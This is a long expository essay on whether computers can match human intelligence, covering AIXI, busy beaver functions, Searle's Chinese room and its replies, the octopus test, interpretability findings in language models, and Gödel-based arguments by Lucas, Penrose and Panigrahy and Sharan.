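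### AIXI, a noncomputable ideal of intelligence

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of general intelligence that is noncomputable. AIXI is an imaginary agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It starts without knowing what environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what has happened so far and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs.

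Suppose AIXI has observed 0, 1, 0, 1 and earns a point for guessing the next digit. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only two programs fit these observations. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 0, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 1. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, so AIXI favours 0 by eight to one.

No computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it considers run forever without producing another observation. Calculating the programs' weights exactly would require identifying these programs, which is a form of the halting problem.

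But engineers can approximate it. Hutter described a version that ignores every program above a chosen length or running time. This version is computable but too slow to be practical, because each extra binary digit of length doubles the number of programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a practical version that uses a restricted set of environments and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being given the rules.

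AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that sums 2⁻ᴷ × V over all computable environments. No computable agent can reach this maximum, but some come as close to it as we like. The total reward in each environment is limited, so an agent's actions after a long enough time hardly affect its score. AIXI's choices up to that time, for every series of observations it could receive, form a finite table, which a program can contain. However, no single program can construct a computable agent for every degree of closeness.

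People also fall far short of perfect intelligence. They overlook simple patterns and lose at chess. So even if perfect intelligence is noncomputable, that doesn't rule out a computer reaching the human level.

### The busy beaver function

The cognitive scientist Bringsjord and his colleagues have argued that people can work out a noncomputable function, one value at a time. The function comes from the mathematician Tibor Radó, who was looking for very simple noncomputable functions in 1962. He considered every Turing machine that has *n* states, uses only the symbols 0 and 1, and starts on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any that halts. Radó also defined Σ(*n*), the largest number of 1s that any halting machine leaves on the tape. Both are called "busy beaver" functions.

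A machine with two states, A and B, can follow these rules:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

Starting in state A, this machine halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s. No other two-state machine that halts takes more steps or leaves more 1s, so S(2) is 6 and Σ(2) is 4.

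If a program could calculate S(*n*) for every *n*, it could solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of 0s. It would run an *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and a machine that hadn't halted by then never would. That problem is also undecidable, so S is noncomputable. Some individual values are known, though. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) list the first four as 1, 6, 21 and 107 in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* and prove that the fifth is 47,176,870.

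Researchers had known since 1989 of a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine halts later. Blanchard and colleagues eliminated duplicates and irrelevant variations, which left 181,385,789 machines. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of behaviour and proves whether a machine halts. The deciders settled all but 13 machines, for which people wrote individual proofs. One of the 13 begins to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step.

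### Does progress on busy beavers show that minds exceed machines?

Bringsjord's group made its case in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006). The book chapter *Hyperminds* sets out the premises, which are roughly these:

1. People have worked out the first few values of Σ.
2. Choose any limit on the size of a Turing machine. From some number *n* onwards, no machine within that limit can determine Σ(*n*).
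3. Anyone who can determine Σ(*n*) can eventually determine Σ(*n* + 1).

The first and third premises imply that people can determine every value. The second implies that a person who was a Turing machine of limited size would be unable to determine some value. So people are not Turing machines of limited size.

The first premise is true for small values. The group counted six, which must refer to a different type of machine from Radó's, since nobody had then proved even the fifth value for his. The second premise is true because there are only finitely many machines of a given size, and Σ eventually outgrows every function that any machine computes. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which a handful of successes can't establish. A machine that could determine five values but never the sixth would have the same record through the fifth.

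History gives the third premise a little support. Radó thought in 1963 that finding the fourth value was hopeless, and Allen Brady, who proved that value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. Both were wrong, but the two proofs came four decades apart, and Blanchard and colleagues now predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth.

A six-state machine called Antihydra shows why. It generates a sequence that starts at 8. Each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2, and each odd number *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts only if the sequence at some point has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody knows how to prove it. Another six-state machine does halt, but only after a number of steps larger than a tower of powers 2^2^2^…, where the number of 2s is itself a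 tower of 65,536 2s.

Mathematicians' axioms also limit which of these values they can prove. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. Proving the value of S(748) would settle whether ZF is consistent, and if ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. People would need further axioms and some way of knowing that those were true, and the third premise assumes that they would always find both.

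According to *Hyperminds*, the group anticipated the objection that the third premise implies people will eventually solve any problem. The group replied that some problems are beyond even machines that can take infinitely many steps, and that people can't solve those either. This reply makes the conclusion less extravagant, but it gives no reason to believe that people can always get from one busy beaver value to the next. The paper's abstract describes the argument as "formidable, not conclusive".

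The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the opposite lesson from busy beavers. According to the blog Conscious Entities, he pointed out that computers have settled many more cases than people have without them. Hertel had offered his work on the fifth value as new evidence for Bringsjord's argument. He reported that 1,468,620 of 1,676,482 five-state machines that standard methods had left undecided never halt. But a computer proved this, after finding patterns in what the machines wrote on their tapes.

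People did write the programs, and Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* credits the earlier values to a mixture of automated methods and "case-by-case cleverness". That cleverness need not be noncomputable. The finished Coq proof is a finite text, so a program that tried every possible text in order of length, and had Coq check each one, would eventually find it, though the search would take far too long to run in practice. People contributed speed, and their success is no evidence that they can do something noncomputable.

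Bringsjord also argues, more simply, that people can conceive of noncomputable functions and reason about them, using notation that no language for Turing machines can directly represent. But reasoning about a function isn't the same as computing it. A proof assistant can check the short proof that no program decides halting, but neither the proof assistant nor a mathematician can decide halting in every case.

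### Would a halting oracle feel anything?

A device that correctly answered every halting question would do something no computer could match. Logicians call such an imaginary device an oracle. It could settle, for instance, Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if the conjecture is false, so asking the oracle whether that machine halts would be enough.

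If something in the brain worked like this, the no-match premise could be true. Aaronson knows of no compelling reason to believe that any physical process can solve noncomputable problems, and he doesn't see how this power would help explain consciousness. An oracle seems just as "robotic" to him as a Turing machine, and giving the brain one would amount to "a big hardware upgrade". In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, Aaronson recalls asking Penrose why he stopped at the halting problem, when the brain might equally solve problems that even a computer with a halting oracle couldn't. A stronger oracle would answer more questions about programs, but that wouldn't help us tell whether it felt pain.

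## Does understanding language need causal powers that programs lack?

A halting oracle would give correct answers that no program could give, but John Searle's best-known argument concerns a program that gives all the right answers. He argued that a computer could reply to questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does and still not understand a word of the language. He concluded that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, and that running a program doesn't supply them.

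### A man who follows rules for Chinese

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs that the AI researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most readers would say he didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could give answers like this too, because they contained a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

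Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that its program explains how people understand them. To test this view, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third. He follows a rule book in English to work out which Chinese symbols to pass back, and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he returns "answers".

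Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, because he understands English. Searle thought it obvious that he wouldn't understand any Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, since it would have nothing that he lacked. He thought the same would hold for any program, since a person could follow its instructions by hand.

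Searle later put the argument more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his version from 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols according to the symbols' shapes.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
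4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle added in 1990 that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's.

Critics object that a computer running a program is more than syntax. Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't add, whereas a running computer is a physical machine whose parts affect one another. Chalmers made the same point by parodying Searle's argument. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a cake. Searle could answer that a cook adds flour and butter while a computer adds nothing comparable, but that is a claim about what computers are made of, and his three premises alone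 don't establish it.

The room is supposed to support the third premise by giving an example of correct syntax without understanding. In most replies, critics therefore argue either that something in the room does understand or that a different program would.

### The systems reply

Defenders of strong AI often agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They reply that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

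Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also thought the reply would imply that far too many things have minds. We can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as input, but nobody wants to say that it understands.

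The memorising argument assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. Copeland challenged this assumption with the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of a player's brain may solve equations that the player couldn't, so a part of a person may be able to do something that the whole person can't.

Others argue that running the program could create a mind separate from both Searle and the whole room. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what the speaker had for breakfast. The answers will reflect memories and opinions that come from the program and its database, and they won't describe Searle. A single program might even answer in Chinese as one person and in Korean as another, with each denying any knowledge of the other's language. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is apparently not Searle,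 so asking him whether he understands won't tell us whether anyone does.

Searle complained that his critics insist without argument that the system must understand, and these examples don't prove that it does. But he set out to prove that running a program can't produce understanding, and showing that the man who runs it doesn't understand isn't enough to prove that.

Penrose finds it implausible that a man's calculations could produce an understanding that never enters his awareness. Many people share this reaction, but Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted that we should trust it. In their example, someone in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. This produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The person might wrongly conclude that light can't be electromagnetic, when in fact the magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible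 waves. Picturing a computer as a man shuffling paper may mislead us in a similar way.

Dennett thought the slowness also mattered in itself, because a creature that takes too long to respond to danger isn't intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that slow thinking is still thinking. If we judge intelligence by performance, Dennett has a point about the room, which might take years to answer one question, but an electronic computer could run the same program quickly.

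### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. According to the robot reply, the computer could likewise connect the word with the thing if it were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs.

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. He added that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, because they accept that understanding requires something besides manipulating symbols.

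The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this rules out only one kind of link between a symbol and the world, the kind that runs through a little man in the middle. On some theories of meaning, a state inside a system represents kiwis if kiwis cause it in the right way. On others, it represents kiwis because it is connected to the system's states for "bird" and "flightless". Neither kind of theory requires the system to be made of neurons or to know that its states mean anything.

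Fodor's reply counts against strong AI, since the program alone would no longer be enough. It doesn't count against machine intelligence, because a robot with a digital computer and a camera is still computable hardware. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who agrees with Searle about the room, thinks that symbols need sensory connections to the world. He argues that even a robot with these connections might lack the feeling of understanding. Lacking that experience wouldn't stop the robot from fetching the right food.

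### The brain simulator reply

Another way to improve the program is to copy a brain. Suppose it simulates every nerve impulse in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories and answering the questions. If we deny that this computer understands, it seems we should also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

In another version of Searle's thought experiment, the man in the room operates a network of water pipes instead of handling symbols. The network has one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A rule book tells the man which valves to open, and once he has opened the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of impulses but not the brain's ability to produce mental states, which is what matters.

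This example relies on a different intuition from the original one. The man's ignorance hardly matters, since he only turns taps, so we have to judge whether water pipes could understand anything. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar intuition when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells releasing chemicals. If the pipes can't understand because no part of them does, the same reasoning would suggest that the brain can't either.

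We already know that brains produce understanding, which gives Searle a reason to treat the two cases differently. But this doesn't tell us what the pipes lack.

### The other minds reply

According to the other minds reply, we should judge a computer's understanding as Turing proposed, by the standard we apply to other people.

Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in other people. He accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even "irresistible", to credit it with a mind. But he thought we should change our judgment if we discovered that a formal program explained its behaviour. We have no such explanation for a dog or a monkey, and we can see that the animal is made of much the same stuff as we are.

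It is reasonable to distinguish understanding from the evidence for it, just as we distinguish a real banknote from a forgery that passes every test a shopkeeper knows. But a detective could trace the forged banknote's history, whereas Searle's test for understanding relies on the disputed claim that a program can't produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of visitors from another planet who speak fluently but don't share our biology. It would be strange to wait for a brain scan before deciding whether they understood us.

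The encyclopedia also raises the question of how understanding could have evolved if creatures without it could behave identically. But Searle doesn't have to accept that understanding has no effects. It may cause a Chinese speaker's answers, even though the rule book causes the same answers in the room. Similarly, an electric motor can move a car as well as a petrol engine does, but petrol still powers the cars that burn it. On this account, the causal premise is true for people, but the no-match premise is false for conversation.

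### What Searle grants about performance

Searle had no objection to weak AI, the use of programs as tools for studying minds. In a later lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he said that a computer can obviously simulate the operations of the brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. This is why Penrose assigns him viewpoint B.

Searle's reason for this answer is weaker than he suggests. He relies on Church's thesis, which covers only what we can describe as a series of steps, and someone who holds viewpoint C denies that we can describe the brain that way. So Searle assumes, without showing, that brains are computable.

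The Chinese room doesn't show it either. Searle supposes that the rule book produces perfect answers. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the scenario as science fiction because no program of the time came close. Someone who thinks no program could converse like a person can reject the thought experiment at the start, but then needs a separate argument for that view, because Searle's applies only if the program succeeds.

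Searle explicitly distinguished performance from understanding. He wrote that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but no mental states that are about anything. He thought a system could likewise match a native speaker's outputs without understanding the language. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a digital computer that is generally intelligent by the performance definition but understands nothing.

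Searle also left open whether silicon could understand. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, defends Searle and quotes him as allowing that a computer's electrical properties might reproduce some of the brain's causal powers. Whitmer thinks Searle would accept that a brain would still understand if matching chips replaced all its neurons. But if someone then wrote a program describing all the chips and ran it on another machine, Searle would deny that the second machine understood. He rejects the claim that a program is sufficient for understanding no matter what runs it.

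In the same lecture, Searle added a separate objection to the idea that brains are computers. He argued that a physical object counts as running a program only because somebody interprets its states as symbols. By the usual definition, he said, even the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the right structure. Ned Block and Chalmers reply that a real computer must also be ready to respond correctly to inputs it hasn't received. If a typist pressed a different key, the computer would show a different letter, but nothing suitable would happen in the wall. This difference remains even if Searle is right about interpretation.

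### What are the brain's causal powers?

Searle compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk or one of photosynthesis to produce sugar, and he thought it equally odd to expect a simulation of the brain to produce a mind. He treated the question of which other materials could do what the brain does as empirical. He allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

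With milk and sugar, though, we know what the product is and can test for it. A chemist can find lactose in a glass of milk whatever animal it came from. Searle named no such test for understanding. He held that any mechanism that produces mental states must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and called this a "trivial consequence" of his view. It is trivial because "equal" here only means able to produce mental states, so it leaves open which features of the brain matter.

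Aaronson objects that attributing consciousness to the brain's "biological causal powers" merely restates the problem, like saying that a sleeping pill works because of its sedative virtue. He thinks anyone who believes that brains differ from a computer that passes the Turing test must say what the difference is, or at least offer a principle for deciding which systems have these powers. Aaronson disagrees with Penrose's theory of the brain but admires him for proposing a definite physical difference.

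Whitmer concedes that we may not yet be able to describe the powers in detail, and leaves that task to research on the brain. This is a fair answer to part of the complaint, since people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. But they could also test other plants by giving them to people in pain. If a chip and a neuron lead to the same behaviour, and behaviour doesn't count as evidence, it is hard to see what experiment would show that the chip lacks the power.

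The comparison with milk also helps show why the argument doesn't restrict performance. A calf can't drink simulated milk, so a machine without a cow's physical powers couldn't feed it. But someone who needs a Chinese letter translated into English can use a computer's translation whether or not the computer understood the letter. A lack of causal powers would matter to general intelligence only if some cognitive tasks were like feeding the calf, in that a simulation wouldn't be enough.

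### Does meaning depend on consciousness?

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief that it is raining and a weather report both have it. Searle distinguished the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of words, which are about things only because people interpret them. He thought the output of computers has only derived intentionality, so a machine that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" does not know that the symbol means four.

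Searle later tied original intentionality to consciousness. Under his connection principle, a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France because she could bring the belief to mind. A calculator's states could not become conscious, so on Searle's view they aren't about anything.

His argument for the principle starts from the fact that we think of things under particular aspects. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle held that only the man's point of view, and no fact about his neurons or behaviour, settles which of the two he wants. He concluded that an unconscious desire can be for water, rather than for H₂O, only because it could become conscious. A functionalist can reply that other facts do settle the matter,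 since the man asks for "water", looks for it in wells and is baffled by the word "H₂O", and that a program could treat the two terms differently too.

The philosopher Terry Horgan draws a similar lesson from the Chinese room. He argues that genuine original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is itself about something. His argument is a version of the phenomenal intentionality view, which holds that meaning ultimately comes from experience. Searle wrote in 1992 that the mind consists of qualia "right down to the ground", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

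If this view is right and no program produces qualia, then no program means anything by its words. This is the closest Searle's argument comes to linking noncomputable qualia with intelligence. Anyone who defines intelligence as acting on thoughts that have original meaning can conclude that no computer running a program is intelligent. But a map also has only derived meaning, and a hiker can still follow it to the right village. A driverless car can use a map too. It must also represent the road accurately enough to stay on it, but whether its representations have original meaning makes no difference to where it goes.

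The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that separates meaning from experience in the other direction. Suppose someone asks a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she correctly says 12, even though she consciously seemed to hear and understand a question about the sum of 10 and 14. If she always answered correctly despite such mismatched experiences, people around her would have good reason to say that she understood addition.

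Other philosophers deny that original meaning needs experience. Fred Dretske traced such meaning to the information one thing carries about another, and thought a state also needs the right history of learning or natural selection to count as a belief. Dennett held that all intentionality, including ours, is derived, because we attribute beliefs to people to predict what they will do. Both views would let us study whether a machine's states have content without first settling whether it feels anything.

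### The octopus test

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that if a system hadn't learned meaning, its performance would show it. They defined meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A system that learns only from form, such as a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, would therefore have no way to learn meaning. They didn't appeal to qualia or causal powers.

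They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can make small talk by following patterns from earlier conversations. When A describes a coconut catapult she has just invented, the octopus may avoid detection by replying that it's a great idea. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to and has never encountered a situation like this one.

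Searle assumes that his room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predict that their octopus would fail, and we can check that prediction against real systems. They tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and its replies were useless. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they argued that no model that learned only from text could solve the problem.

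That prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had also learned only from text, yet it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later models wrote essays and computer programs and passed professional examinations. When someone asked ChatGPT about Searle's hamburger in 2024, it explained what a hamburger is and how one differs from the word "hamburger".

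Bender and Koller could point out that the octopus heard only two people's conversations. GPT-3 learned from a large part of the internet, which contains plenty of advice about bears, and many newer models also learn from images. The bear question has been public since 2020, so a good answer to it from a recent model is weak evidence. But the claim about "Three plus five equals" covered every model that learns from text alone, however much text it has. If critics now say that such a model can answer well and still grasp no meaning, their argument no longer implies that the model will perform badly and, like Searle's, doesn't rule out machines that perform intelligently.

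ChatGPT's statements about itself don't help settle whether it understands language, because a model trained on writing from both sides of the debate can produce either answer. In a single 2024 conversation, its output first included a claim that it understood English words, and later included agreement that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension.

### Looking inside language models

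Examining how a model produces its answers is a better way to find out whether it relies on shallow patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review research that does this. They argue that the evidence no longer fits the sceptical view of language models as enormous tables of word statistics. A simple program of that kind counts how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a", for example, and continues the sentence accordingly.

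Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding means finding a rule that unifies many facts.

Their main example of a concept comes from a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues. A layer of such a model appears to represent far more concepts than it has artificial neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the layer's activity while keeping most of its units close to zero. This network has many more units than the original layer. Ideally, each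 unit corresponds to a single concept, or "feature".

One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", the same references in other languages or a picture. It was most active only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it didn't just represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. Templeton and colleagues then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its own orange colour and suspension cables. Before the change, it had answered that it was an AI without a physical form.

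This experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, as well as being active when the bridge comes up. It is also evidence against the idea that the model stores each phrase about the bridge separately.

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a network spends a long time apparently memorising its training examples and then suddenly becomes good at examples it has never seen. The change usually comes with a drop in the network's internal complexity. A network that learns sums, for instance, might at first store thousands of separate answers and later replace them with a compact method that also works for new sums.

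The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Beckmann and Queloz point out. Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real features. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues warned that the features may not generalise beyond the data used to find them, and Heap and colleagues argued that some may be statistical artefacts. Models use more sophisticated mechanisms, but they also still memorise passages word for word and exploit superficial correlations, so we can't tell from a correct answer which kind of mechanism produced it.

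A sceptic can also object that a feature may track the bridge without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the model uses the feature to make successful predictions, and that training selected it for this use, so there is a sense in which the feature is wrong when it activates for something else. On theories that explain meaning by causes, use and history, this is evidence of meaning. It would not persuade Searle, because a feature is a pattern of numbers, and he could in principle calculate them all by hand in his room without learning that they had anything to do with a bridge.

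Searle denies that any computation is enough for understanding, so no discovery about a model's computations could answer him. Such discoveries do help explain models' performance. A network that has learned a general method for addition can get new sums right, whether or not it means anything by "4".

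## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians can do what no computer can?

A program can add two numbers by following a method, but mathematicians also have to decide which methods to trust. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that this ability lets the human mind do things no machine can, and Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989. Searle imagined a program that gives perfect answers without understanding them, but Lucas and Penrose think there are correct answers that no program can reach. If they are right, the no-match premise is true of at least one human ability. Both arguments rely on theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

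### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system of arithmetic consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A typical axiom is that no natural number comes before 0 (Wrigley, *Gödel and the nature of the mind*). The axioms and rules must be exact enough for a computer to check any proof, so a program can list all the theorems one by one. The best-known such system is Peano arithmetic, or PA. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

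Gödel's first theorem is that every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about numbers. He translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers, which let him construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), we could check the proof by a calculation that F can carry out. F would then also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

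We can add G(F) to F as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

The second theorem is that a consistent system F of this kind cannot prove Con(F), the formula that expresses its own consistency. The proof of the first theorem is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out.

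G(F) states that every number passes a certain test, which a computer can run on any given number. Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that a particular program never halts also have this form. Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that a consistent system is also sound for statements of this form. If F proved that every number passes a test when 900 fails it, F would be inconsistent, because the test's steps on 900 can be written as a proof in F that 900 fails.

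### Lucas's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* presents Lucas's argument as a challenge to a machine that produces theorems of arithmetic. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone claims that a particular machine has the same mathematical abilities as the human mind.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
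3. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G(F).
4. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine.

The fourth step is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent.

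People are not always good at judging whether a set of axioms is consistent. Aaronson is very confident that PA is consistent, and the standard axioms of set theory, ZF, seem consistent to him too. But he has no idea whether they remain consistent when someone adds an axiom about certain enormous infinities. He reaches these judgments by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from doing the same. If we let the computer assume that F is consistent, as Lucas's mathematician does, it can prove G(F) too.

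### Penrose's first argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose stated the argument in terms of programs that never halt. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, reconstructs it along these lines:

1. Number all the programs, and write C(*q*, *n*) for what happens when program *q* runs on input *n*. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. When A receives *q* and *n*, it halts only if it has established that C(*q*, *n*) never halts.
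2. Suppose also that A is sound, so it never halts by mistake.
3. Consider what A does when both its inputs are the same number *n*. This depends on *n* alone, so some program on the list does exactly the same thing. Call it program *k*.
4. Now give A the inputs *k* and *k*. This is the same computation as C(*k*, *k*). If it halted, A would have established that C(*k*, *k*) never halts, and A would be wrong. So it never halts.
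5. We have just established that C(*k*, *k*) never halts. A has not, because it would have had to halt to do so. A therefore doesn't contain all our methods.

We could reach the last step only because we took A to be sound. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. In 1995 nine critics discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose (1996) noted in his reply that none of them had disputed this conclusion. McDermott accepts it and considers it harmless. Our reasoning might follow a program that isn't sound, or a sound program that we can't tell is sound.

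### A program that does the opposite

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same construction to prove a limit on AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They consider an AI system A that examines programs. A program is "well-behaved" if it halts on every input. For each program, A can output "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

In the simplest version, A always answers, and always gives the same answer to the same question. As in the proof that no program decides halting, we write a program that asks A about the program itself and then does the opposite. It loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A gives any other answer.

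Suppose A never makes a false claim. A can't answer "well-behaved", because the program would then loop and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer and the program stops, which means the program is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to answer "don't know". Anyone who assumes that A makes no false claims can therefore prove in a few lines that the program is well-behaved, which A can't correctly assert.

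Panigrahy and Sharan define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three. A version of the theorem holds even when time is limited. For any number of steps, say a trillion, they construct a program that queries A about whether the program will still be running after a trillion steps, and that stops if A answers yes. An accurate A must either work for almost a trillion steps or give no answer. Someone who trusts A has a short proof that the program will still be running after a trillion steps.

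Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people surpass machines. The person gets the answer from an assumption about A that A can't safely make about itself in this case, but a second computer could make it. Some other program would cause the same trouble for that computer, and, in a sense, another would for a person. Suppose a program sends Ann a message asking whether it will halt, loops forever if she replies yes, and halts if she replies anything else. Ann can't correctly reply yes, but a computer that assumes she never makes a false claim can work out that the program will halt.

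The two cases differ in that the question about A is purely mathematical, because A is a program, whereas the question about Ann depends on her brain. Aaronson thinks the most plausible versions of Penrose's argument rely on this difference, since we know how computers work inside and don't yet know how brains do. But our ignorance of how Ann's brain works doesn't suggest that it does anything noncomputable.

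The definition of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than the performance definition of general intelligence. A system that solved every problem people care about would not meet the stricter definition, because of one program written to contradict the system. People are not accurate in the sense the theorem requires, so a machine could do about as well as they do without being accurate in that sense either.

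### People make mistakes

When Turing considered the objection from Gödel's theorem, he saw no reason to demand that an intelligent machine never make a mistake, since people make them too. McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in it.

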